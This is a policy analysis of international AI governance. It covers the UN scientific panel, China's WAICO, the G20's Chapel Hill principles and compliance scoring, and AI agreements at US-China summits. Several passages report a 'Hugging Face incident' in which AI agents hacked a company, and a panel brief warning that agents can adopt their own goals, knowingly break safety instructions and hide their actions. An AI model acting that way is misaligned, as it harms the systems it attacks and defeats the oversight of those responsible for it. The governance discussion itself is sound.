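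Solving a weakest-link problem requires the participation of every country whose weak safeguards could cause the harm, which may not mean all 193 members of the UN. A government with no safety rules adds little to the risk that a new model escapes human control if its country has no advanced developers or large data centres. An agreement between the United States, China and a few others could therefore cover most of that risk. Universal membership becomes more important if developers relocate or if many more countries learn to build such models.

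Best-shot goods need even fewer participants. One government or company can pay for the research, but it may then keep a safety technique secret for commercial or military reasons. Each country may also wait for another to pay. A global body could fund the research or publish the results, but so could a small group.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* contains proposals of all three kinds. The statement recommends agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting, which is a largely additive task. It would also require developers to show that a model is safe before deploying it if its capabilities exceed a set threshold. That is closer to a weakest-link task, because one careless developer could undo the others' precautions. The call for independent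 research on safety and verification is mostly about best-shot goods.

### One institution or many?

Even if a problem requires every major state to take part, they could work through one organisation or several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They call governance centralised when a single global body has authority over an issue, and fragmented when the issue is handled by a patchwork of bodies with different members and rules. Trade, mostly under the World Trade Organization (WTO), is near the centralised end, while environmental policy is much more fragmented.

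A central body can save money and effort. Because there are hundreds of environmental treaties, governments must pay for travel to many meetings and write many similar reports, which is hardest for poor countries. Separate AI bodies would also compete for the same scarce technical experts.

Authority is the other main advantage. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty was therefore making the goals of another harder to achieve. No institution had the power to settle the conflict, which lasted until governments amended the protocol. The WTO, by contrast, has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A powerful AI body could discourage useful work elsewhere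 in the same way.

But Cihon and colleagues warn that central institutions are slow to set up. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26% in 1947. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce cuts of 38% among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

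A single global institution could also be brittle, meaning that it might be unable to adapt or that its failure might do unusual damage. Lobbyists would need to influence only one organisation, and if a flagship AI agency failed publicly, governments might reject better proposals later. If there are several bodies, the others can keep working when one fails. But powerful states and companies can afford to lobby in every forum, so having several bodies is not a reliable defence against them.

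Broad membership can also weaken the rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations, partly so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway. An AI treaty that both Washington and Beijing could sign might face the same trade-off. The trade-off is particularly awkward for a weakest-link problem, because strict rules without one of the main developers and weak rules with all of them can both fail to strengthen the weakest link.

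One problem with fragmentation is forum shopping, in which governments choose the institution most likely to give them the result they want. Rich countries resisted dealing with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, where poor countries had more influence, and pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Opponents of landmines left slow UN talks and obtained a ban through a separate treaty, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

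Cihon and colleagues did not come down in favour of either centralised or fragmented governance. They thought a well-designed central body could work, but that a badly designed one would be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. They also conceded that the obstacle might be geopolitics rather than institutional structure. If the leading states do not want limits on their technology, a new institution will not persuade them to accept any.

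### A regime complex

The Carnegie Endowment expects several institutions to share the work in what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no single body in charge. In climate policy, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science, countries negotiate under a UN convention, and separate funds pay for projects in poorer countries.

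For AI, Carnegie lists four functions:

- building scientific understanding
- setting standards
- sharing the benefits
- protecting collective security

Different institutions can handle different problems. Almost any country can usefully join a scientific review, but a group that discusses how to stop the theft of advanced models may need to be small and secretive. Governments can also start with informal promises and leave treaties for later.

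This arrangement fits the public-goods classification fairly well, because the tasks differ in whose participation they need, but it does not guarantee that the right states will join the right group. Institutions may duplicate work or leave gaps, and rival states may set up competing bodies. Carnegie cites cyberspace as a warning, where discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation.

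### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN took on the scientific function first. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts come from all regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

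The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, less than a year after the panel was created. The report covers seven areas, including security, the economy and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

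On September 21 the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Such a brief could be useful to rival states because Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American company's account of its own accident, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese company's account.

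This speed is consistent with Cihon and colleagues' argument about slowness, because their examples were agreements with burdensome obligations, while the panel can only assess evidence. Even assessing evidence may be difficult. Critics whom LawAI surveyed before the panel existed noted that almost two decades of international assessments had preceded the IPCC, and that researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Chatham House adds that even national regulators depend largely on what developers choose to report.

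Politics could also damage the panel's credibility, as Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, discusses in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that consider political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Governments could ignore the panel's findings if it disregarded their concerns, but deferring to them would give other scientists less reason to trust it.

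Governments are supposed to discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) lists companies, academics and civil society among the participants. That breadth is useful for hearing from countries without advanced AI companies, but a two-day annual meeting is much less suited to an emergency.

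### American opposition and a Chinese alternative

The American government objects to going much further. In his speech to the General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that the leading countries must share information about emerging dangers.

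Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, repeated Trump's position at the Security Council. He said that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. This wording leaves very little room for a body that could license models or inspect laboratories.

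China is more favourable, at least in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. This position has required little of Beijing so far, because American opposition makes intrusive oversight unlikely. China would face a harder choice if a UN agency asked to inspect confidential Chinese models.

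China has founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports that ten of the signatories are African. Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Sudan signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

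By November 9 WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said China was still working to bring the organisation into operation. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and invited more countries to join.

WAICO aims to be global, but its founding members make up only about a fifth of the UN's membership, and the United States is not among them. The US absence matters little for training officials in Laos or Togo, and may even help if WAICO pays for work that Washington will not fund. But it is a serious problem for safeguards on the most advanced models, because the United States is one of the two main rivals.

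The new organisation, WAICO, could complement the UN. Guterres attended the signing, and WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It could also become one of the competing bodies that Carnegie warned about. The United States is promoting a coalition called Pax Silica, which Chatham House describes as an arrangement for economic advantage and secure supply chains. At the coalition's June 2026 summit, the senior American official Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework and urged partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

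Countries do not necessarily have to choose a side. Four ASEAN members have signed the WAICO agreement, which fits the region's policy of multi-alignment. They may gain training and investment from both powers. It is much less certain that they can persuade the two powers to talk to each other through these organisations, since neither Pax Silica nor WAICO includes both.

### Could a compact on extreme risks succeed?

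Chatham House considers enforceable agreements between the United States and China "politically untenable" at present. It cites American reluctance to limit industry, Chinese objections to inspections, and underfunded institutions. The UN is suffering spending cuts, and national regulators have far less money than the companies they oversee. Britain promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

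In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank led by Sundeep Waslekar, launched a proposal in Geneva for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) explains that the compact would set minimum safeguards without creating a central regulator. It would cover AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could lead to an irreversible loss of human control.

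The proposal depends on the claim that governments are already moving in the same direction. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the compact, describes how it could work:

1. Governments would identify the most powerful models partly by the computing used to train them, with a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. They would also look at what the models can do.
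2. Developers would test these models for dangerous capabilities before release.
3. Companies would report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a harmful autonomous cyberattack, within about 72 hours.

Some evidence suggests that national approaches are converging. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards committee both use a reference point near 10²⁶ operations. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

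However, much of the American evidence is weaker than it looks. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks agencies to design a scheme that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, but participation is voluntary. The proposed federal law is still a discussion draft. New York's 72-hour rule for reporting incidents is a state law, which a president cannot offer to China as a national commitment. Some other examples are policies of single companies or laboratories.

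The details could also cause trouble. The top of the proposed threshold is ten times the bottom, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations might face scrutiny in one country but not in another. Better algorithms could let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, which is why the Strategic Foresight Group wants regular reviews. The 72-hour deadline would help investigators learn from an accident, but it is too long for officials who have a few hours to decide whether they are under attack. A company's report to its own government would not help the rival unless that government shared it.

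GCSP's article lists large-scale manipulation and cyberattacks alongside biological weapons and loss of control. Manipulation looks like a poor subject for a first agreement between China and the United States. China's rules for chatbots restrict content that it considers a threat to state power, and an American government could hardly accept that definition of manipulation. An agreement on biological weapons would be easier, because neither state would want terrorists to have them.

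Chatham House and the Strategic Foresight Group disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chatham House is sceptical about enforceable agreements, while the Strategic Foresight Group proposes common minimum standards that each country would apply through its own laws. National enforcement avoids China's objection to foreign inspectors, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. GCSP's article predicts that governments will keep some test results classified, so Beijing and Washington might have to take each other's word that their models had passed, which is a serious defect for a weakest-link problem.

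The Strategic Foresight Group proposes "demand-side governance" as a partial answer. Countries that do not build advanced models can use their markets, energy supplies and public purchasing to influence the companies that do. India, for example, could refuse to buy any model that had not passed an agreed test. A developer could not avoid such a rule by moving its headquarters, because the rule would depend on where it sold its models. But Chatham House reports that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they fear losing access to the best technology. A large group of countries could threaten to refuse a model more credibly than any one country could, if its members did not abandon the agreed rule when a company offered them a better deal.

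Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. The Hugging Face incident was a small test of this idea. Within about three months, the UN panel had analysed it and the two rivals had agreed to set up an incident channel, but Trump had rejected global regulation at the General Assembly. A worse accident might change his position, but it might also lead each government to blame the other, especially if they had not agreed beforehand on how to investigate accidents.

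## What can the G20 do for AI cooperation?

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it is much smaller than the UN. On September 2, 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a joint statement about AI and other new technologies. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) lists China, Russia, the United States and Europe among the statement's supporters. The value of such an agreement depends a good deal on how G20 members write their texts.

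### How members write a G20 text

A new country takes over the G20 presidency each December and chooses the year's themes. For 2026 the United States chose lighter regulation, affordable energy and new technologies. It set up a working group for each theme and a fourth on trade, according to Brookings' *America's G20 opportunity*.

G20 negotiations run on two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors handle economic policy. The leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, handle most other subjects with the relevant ministers and draft the declaration that leaders issue at the summit.

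Any G20 member can object to any sentence in a joint text. Suppose Canada proposed that members report serious AI accidents to one another within 72 hours. If the American sherpa objected, the drafters could drop the sentence or soften it so that members "aim to" share information "where appropriate". G20 texts contain many such phrases.

Softening the wording does not always secure agreement. When finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, on August 31 and September 1, 2026, China objected to four paragraphs. The American hosts published the text anyway as a G20 Chair's Statement (2026), with a footnote naming China and the paragraphs it opposed. One was a call for countries with large external surpluses to remove distortions that hold down consumption at home, a common complaint about China. The other three were about monitoring such imbalances, energy trade disruptions, and debt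 relief. China did not object to the paragraphs that mention AI.

Members can use the G20 to agree on a common set of minimum commitments on AI, and it gives officials from rival states a regular reason to meet. Its agreements are not binding, even when every member accepts them. The G20 has no inspectors to send to data centres and cannot penalise governments that ignore their promises.

The G20 also lacks continuity because it has no permanent secretariat to look after the previous year's projects. *Trump's G20 agenda* (Manyane, 2025) reports that the United States cleared South Africa's material from the G20 website when it took over the presidency. The University of Toronto still keeps copies of G20 documents, but this does not oblige a new presidency to continue its predecessor's work.

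### From Osaka to Johannesburg

At the Osaka summit in 2019, G20 leaders endorsed a set of AI principles drawn from those the OECD had adopted a few weeks earlier. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, list five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
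- accountability

The principles are not binding, but the G20 brought China, Russia and India into an agreement written by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include them. This is probably the most useful thing the G20 has done on AI. Later presidencies added material on topics that interested the host country.

| Year | Host | What members did on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Collected examples of national policies that apply the principles; held a dialogue on AI in the pandemic |
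| 2021 | Italy | Welcomed policy examples for helping small firms and start-ups adopt AI |
| 2022 | Indonesia | Highlighted uses in tourism, disaster response and the fight against corruption |
| 2023 | India | Promised to promote international cooperation and further discussion of international AI governance |
| 2024 | Brazil | Drew attention to biased algorithms in hiring and promotion |
| 2025 | South Africa | Welcomed the work of a task force on AI and data governance; reaffirmed the 2019 principles |

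None of these steps required a member to test a model, report an accident or let anyone into a laboratory. The fourth Osaka principle, on security and safety, was the obvious one for rival states to develop, but no presidency made it the centre of its work.

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 because, Trump said, South Africa discriminates against its white minority. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that South Africa rejects the allegation and that experts call it baseless. South Africa still issued a leaders' declaration on the first day, although Argentina said it could not endorse the text. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* describes the declaration's section on AI, which referred back to the promises made in New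 Delhi and Rio.

*The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), concludes that a member cannot veto a declaration by staying away. That is good for the G20 as an institution but less reassuring for AI cooperation between rivals, because the declaration went ahead without the United States, the leading country in AI.

### What ministers accepted at Chapel Hill

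Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the United States would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cites Reuters for this and adds that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The guest list favoured industry, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attending in person and Elon Musk taking part by video.

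Ministers agreed on two documents. One of them, the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026), has six parts, on pro-innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains. In the sentence that matters most for international cooperation, ministers ask each government to write its own rules for new technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over them, while allowing for international discussions.

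*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains 24 aims that cover a technology from research through testing and sale to widespread use. The aims are in three groups, each beginning with the words "We aim to". Under the principles, governments should offer regulatory sandboxes, speed up permits for pilot projects, and consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. They should apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately handle.

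Under the Carolina approach, the regulator that already approves medical devices would also handle a hospital's AI system for reading X-rays. The government would add a rule only if medical law left a gap, for example because the system kept changing after its approval.

The wording gave Washington less than it asked for, although TechRepublic's headline suggests otherwise. Neither document commits governments to avoid creating new oversight bodies. A government that thinks its existing law is inadequate could found an AI safety agency without contradicting anything it accepted, and the EU can defend its AI Act on the same ground. Ministers also endorsed "risk-based approaches" where appropriate, a phrase that Europeans use for their own law. TechRepublic nevertheless describes the principles as focused on demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones, a focus that Huang argued for at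 the meeting.

The sentence on sovereignty suited almost everyone. The American government does not want foreigners regulating its companies, China wants to keep its own rules on what chatbots may write, and the EU wants to protect its AI law. TechRepublic sees China's agreement as tactical pragmatism and suggests that both China and the US gain from weak outside constraints as their companies compete. That is plausible, but China would have had little reason to object anyway, because the text did not affect its domestic rules.

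The two documents use the word "safety" only once, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners. Ministers wrote repeatedly of "secure and trustworthy" AI and of protecting people from risks, but they did not mention loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or accident reporting, although OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier. Henna Virkkunen, a senior European Commissioner, raised the vulnerabilities that rogue models had exposed and said that agreement among so many countries was not easy.

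The finance ministers in Asheville were franker, acknowledging that AI could create risks for the financial sector. They also welcomed the attention to fraud, including fraud that exploits AI, from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, told them AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The ministers may have been franker because finance officials have a specific loss to fear and regulators who deal with it every day.

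G20 support for the Osaka principles also weakened. Leaders had reaffirmed them in New Delhi and Johannesburg, but ministers at Chapel Hill did no more than "acknowledge" them as part of the G20's previous work. Stan argues that agreed language of this kind is harder to undo than a speech, because national regulators treat it as a reference point. The treatment of the Osaka principles suggests that it is still not very hard to undo, since a new presidency can leave an old text in place and stop using it.

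### South Africa and the Miami summit

After announcing the agreement, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). That number is odd, because the G20 has 21 members and the United States was then excluding one of them. The ministers' statement refers only to those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would be accurate regardless of which members attended.

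South Africa's exclusion began with the first meeting of the American G20 presidency. Particle's *U.S. Takes G20 Helm, Bars South Africa From First 2026 Meetings* reports that every member except South Africa received an invitation to the sherpas' session in December 2025. Trump attributed his decision partly to a dispute over protocol. The United States had offered to send a local embassy official to the G20 handover ceremony, and South Africa refused to let its president hand over to someone so junior.

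Kostina's *Прошли демаршем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that most G20 members opposed excluding South Africa because they feared it would damage the group's legitimacy and its work with the Global South. Their opposition had no visible effect. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported in late October that the American invitation list for the leaders' summit left out South Africa and added Poland, which is not a member. South Africa was still off the list in the week before the summit.

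So consensus protects a member less than it seems to, because a government has to attend a meeting to object, and the host decides who attends. SAIIA warns that future presidencies could follow the precedent. It also asks what will become of the troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together to provide continuity, now that the current host has banned the previous one.

An American president is unlikely to treat China this way while he wants an agreement with it. But AI cooperation could suffer indirectly if middle powers conclude that a G20 seat depends on the host's goodwill. They may then put more effort into bodies such as WAICO, which the United States does not belong to.

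Washington also narrowed the agenda. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), two anonymous delegates said that American negotiators at a June session wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". The White House did not immediately comment.

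Technology remains on the programme for the leaders' summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a magazine produced with the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group, lists innovation as one of the three themes and includes an article by Xi titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance". The wording of the leaders' declaration will show whether China pressed the point. If leaders copy the Chapel Hill language, Xi will have accepted a text in which governance is a national matter. A sentence on shared AI dangers would be a real change, since ministers did not include one in September.

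### Does the G20 insulate AI from rivalry?

Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is much more optimistic about the forum. He reports that none of the 71 G20 documents he collected uses the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing AI governance. The cooperative wording lasted through the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, under hosts as different as China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. He thinks the members deliberately kept AI governance separate from their other conflicts.

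A consensus text that does not describe China and the United States as racing each other is weak evidence that they have put their rivalry aside, because negotiators from either country could strike out any sentence that did. Intent is even harder to establish, because published texts do not reveal what the negotiators were trying to do.

It would be more impressive if rivals had accepted an obligation in the G20 that they refused elsewhere, such as a duty to warn each other about stolen models, but Turobov gives no example of this. He concedes that practical collaboration may be limited, and that the documents leave the ownership of AI systems and the market power of AI companies largely unexamined. He argues that the documents still matter because they restrict what governments can later do, give regulators common reference points, and create an institutional memory that officials can use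 when tensions ease.

The American presidency has been a hard test of Turobov's argument, but one piece of evidence supports it. In the same week, China refused to join a consensus among finance ministers and accepted one among innovation ministers, so AI did prove easier to agree on than trade. However, the finance text called on surplus countries to change their economic policies, while the AI text left every government free to continue as before.

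The consensus at Chapel Hill was also brief. Ministers there recognised the importance of protecting trade secrets and of remedies against their misappropriation. Six days later, US agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation. Both governments had just endorsed a principle that covers such disputes, but the G20 had no procedure for hearing or investigating the accusation. Later in September, the two countries agreed bilaterally on an incident channel.

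The G20 has also done poorly at carrying its commitments forward. In 2023 its leaders promised to advance discussions on international governance for AI. In 2026 ministers emphasised national sovereignty and only allowed for such discussions. The same governments could agree to both statements because neither required much of them. Repeated consensus shows that officials from rival states are willing to keep meeting and drafting together when relations are bad, which has some value, but it is poor evidence that AI policy is protected from the rivalry.

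### What the compliance scores measure

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep a selection of their promises. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then converts the average into a percentage. An average of 0 becomes 50%, so the G20 would score 50% on a promise that every member had only partly kept.

Raina and Batra assessed how well G20 members kept their New Delhi promise to promote international cooperation and further discussions on AI governance, and all 20 members they examined scored 100%. Rapson and Kirton (2024) report that members have historically fully met only 54% of G20 commitments.

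The scoring rules explain this. A member had to promote cooperation and further discussion of governance in some way, and one action could satisfy both conditions. A verbal affirmation could count as promoting cooperation. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN resolution that any other country could also have cited, because the General Assembly had adopted it by consensus.

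The United States and China both received full marks for keeping the promise during a period in which Washington tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China. The scores were accurate because the promise did not cover export controls, but the promise was almost impossible to break.

*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of the 174 commitments that leaders made in Rio, none of them on AI. The closest to AI was a pledge to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility, which scored 79% for compliance. China complied fully and the United States partially.

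Members' compliance averaged 70% across all 13 commitments. China scored 77%, while the United States came last with 27% and failed outright on eight commitments. Joe Biden's government had accepted the Rio declaration, but Donald Trump's was in office for most of the period that Wu and Kaur examined. The low score therefore suggests that a G20 promise may not survive a change of government. A rival relying on an American commitment about AI would have to allow for the next election, and other governments can reverse their positions too.

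### Could the G20 do more?

Turobov proposes that the G20 move from principles to practice through pilot programmes, ways of aligning regulation, and shared frameworks for evaluating AI. Aligning regulation has become harder since Chapel Hill, where ministers told one another to write their own policies. Pilots are easier because members already plan to try AI in public services and measure the results, but a hospital trial in Brazil and another in Japan do not amount to cooperation unless officials agree to compare them.

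Shared evaluation has better prospects. Ministers at Chapel Hill encouraged members to advance "measurement science for AI", meaning better ways to measure what a system can do and how reliably it does it. They also noted that AI could help trading partners compare safety and testing data. American and Chinese scientists could cite these statements to defend work on common test methods against political criticism, and neither side would have to hand over a model. The work would still need funding and a host for longer than one G20 presidency.

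Rapson and Kirton suggest instead using AI to make the G20 itself more effective. They trained a model on past compliance, economic conditions and features of each commitment, and it predicted compliance with over 80% accuracy. Sherpas could use such a tool to spot promises that members are likely to break. But if they simply chose the promises with the best predicted scores, they would produce more commitments that are easy to keep, like the one on AI in New Delhi.

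Finance offers the most useful model for a larger G20 role in AI. The G20 cannot do long technical work itself, but its members can ask an organisation with permanent staff to do it. They set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and both American and Chinese authorities belong to it. At Asheville, finance ministers said they looked forward to the Board's paper on sound practices for adopting AI. Like the G20, the Board cannot force governments to follow its recommendations, but its staff can continue their work when the G20 presidency changes each December.

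A version of the Financial Stability Board for AI in general would be what Washington asked members not to create. G20 members could avoid that objection by asking the existing board to study how an AI-driven attack might spread between banks, and whom regulators in New York and Shanghai should call when it does. This would cover only a small part of the danger from AI, but the American and Chinese governments both have banks to protect, and their regulators already know one another.

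The board's origins also suggest when members might accept something bigger. In *Globale Ordnungspolitik in der Krise*, Rieck Moncayo and Rischbieter consider the response to the 2008 financial crisis the G20's greatest achievement, but argue that decisions often became vague and had no effect as the agenda grew over the following decade. In 2008, governments quickly agreed on measures that helped to stabilise the economy. Every member was losing money at once, and governments could act with tools they already had. An AI accident might not hurt all members equally, and they have far fewer tested tools for responding to it.

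G20 members recently examined the group's problems in the *G20@20 Review Report* (2025), which South Africa published at the end of its presidency. The report assessed the first full cycle of presidencies since 2008. According to the G20 Research Group, it repeatedly notes that summit performance has declined and needs to improve. Its recommendations were for a second cycle that began with the United States. The US government had boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and it then removed South Africa's documents from the G20 website.

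Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and South Africa says it will attend the British summit. In his article in the Miami summit magazine, Prime Minister Andy Burnham names AI and climate as subjects for the 2027 agenda. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, so it has experience of getting both countries to agree on a text. Britain could realistically aim to restore safety to the G20's language on AI and give the Financial Stability Board a defined task, neither of which requires a new institution.

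## Do regional forums bring rivals to the table?

American and Chinese leaders see each other at APEC as well as at the G20. APEC has included both countries since 1991, and supporters of regional institutions argue that such forums gain influence by hosting competing powers. The two countries' presidents have met in person six times since the start of 2023, including four times around an APEC summit.

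| Date | Place | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, near San Francisco | APEC | Officials to hold talks on AI risks |
| November 2024 | Lima | APEC | Humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Busan | APEC | A general promise to continue cooperating on AI |
| May 2026 | Beijing | State visit | Shared guardrails for the most powerful models, according to press reports |
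| September 2026 | Washington | State visit | A channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | APEC | Humans to be involved in military decisions, according to the American side |

### What the presidents agreed

The Woodside meeting followed a bad year for relations between China and the United States. China had cut off several military contacts when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. At Woodside, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) reports that the officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed technical risks and global governance. Biden's government did not hold a second round of talks.

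The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was more specific. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The promise is narrow because an AI system could still analyse the radar and satellite data used to warn a president of incoming missiles. If its analysis was wrong, a human would make the decision on bad information. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggests that the two sides break the path to a nuclear decision into steps, look for the dangers in each, and agree on red lines.

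In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi may have extended the principle to conventional forces. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement to CNBC in two ways the day after the meeting. He said that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and also that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Only the second promise would let a commander send a swarm of drones into a city and leave the drones to choose whom to kill, because a human would have launched the operation but taken no part in choosing the targets.

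The Chinese account leaves unclear which version Xi accepted, if either. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention weapons or armed forces. Until Beijing confirms it, a military agreement is weaker than the one from Lima, which Sun, a Chinese scholar, treats as an established consensus.

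The state visits of 2026 produced more practical plans. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the two sides agreed in Beijing to set up shared guardrails, but neither government has published the details. The Washington summit is better documented. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, besides the incident channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz reports was due to meet by November. Analysts told CBS News that the summit had brought no breakthrough, but that its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

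Time probably explains part of the difference. The Washington summit lasted three days. The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the presidents also discussed farm exports, Iran and Taiwan. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that leaders may want to start with a relatively easy subject, such as agriculture, and that AI and chip controls are more contentious. Leaders can use an hour to approve a sentence that officials have already drafted, but they need longer to agree on who should take the call if an AI agent attacks a power station.

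### What APEC added

APEC's main contribution was to give the presidents a reason to travel. In 2023 a state visit to Washington would have been awkward for both Biden and Xi, but Xi could fly to California for an APEC summit without appearing to make a concession. The summit date also gave officials a deadline. The Busan meeting led to the later state visits, since Trump announced afterwards that he would go to China in 2026 and that Xi would then come to the United States. APEC therefore deserves some credit for what the presidents agreed in each other's capitals.

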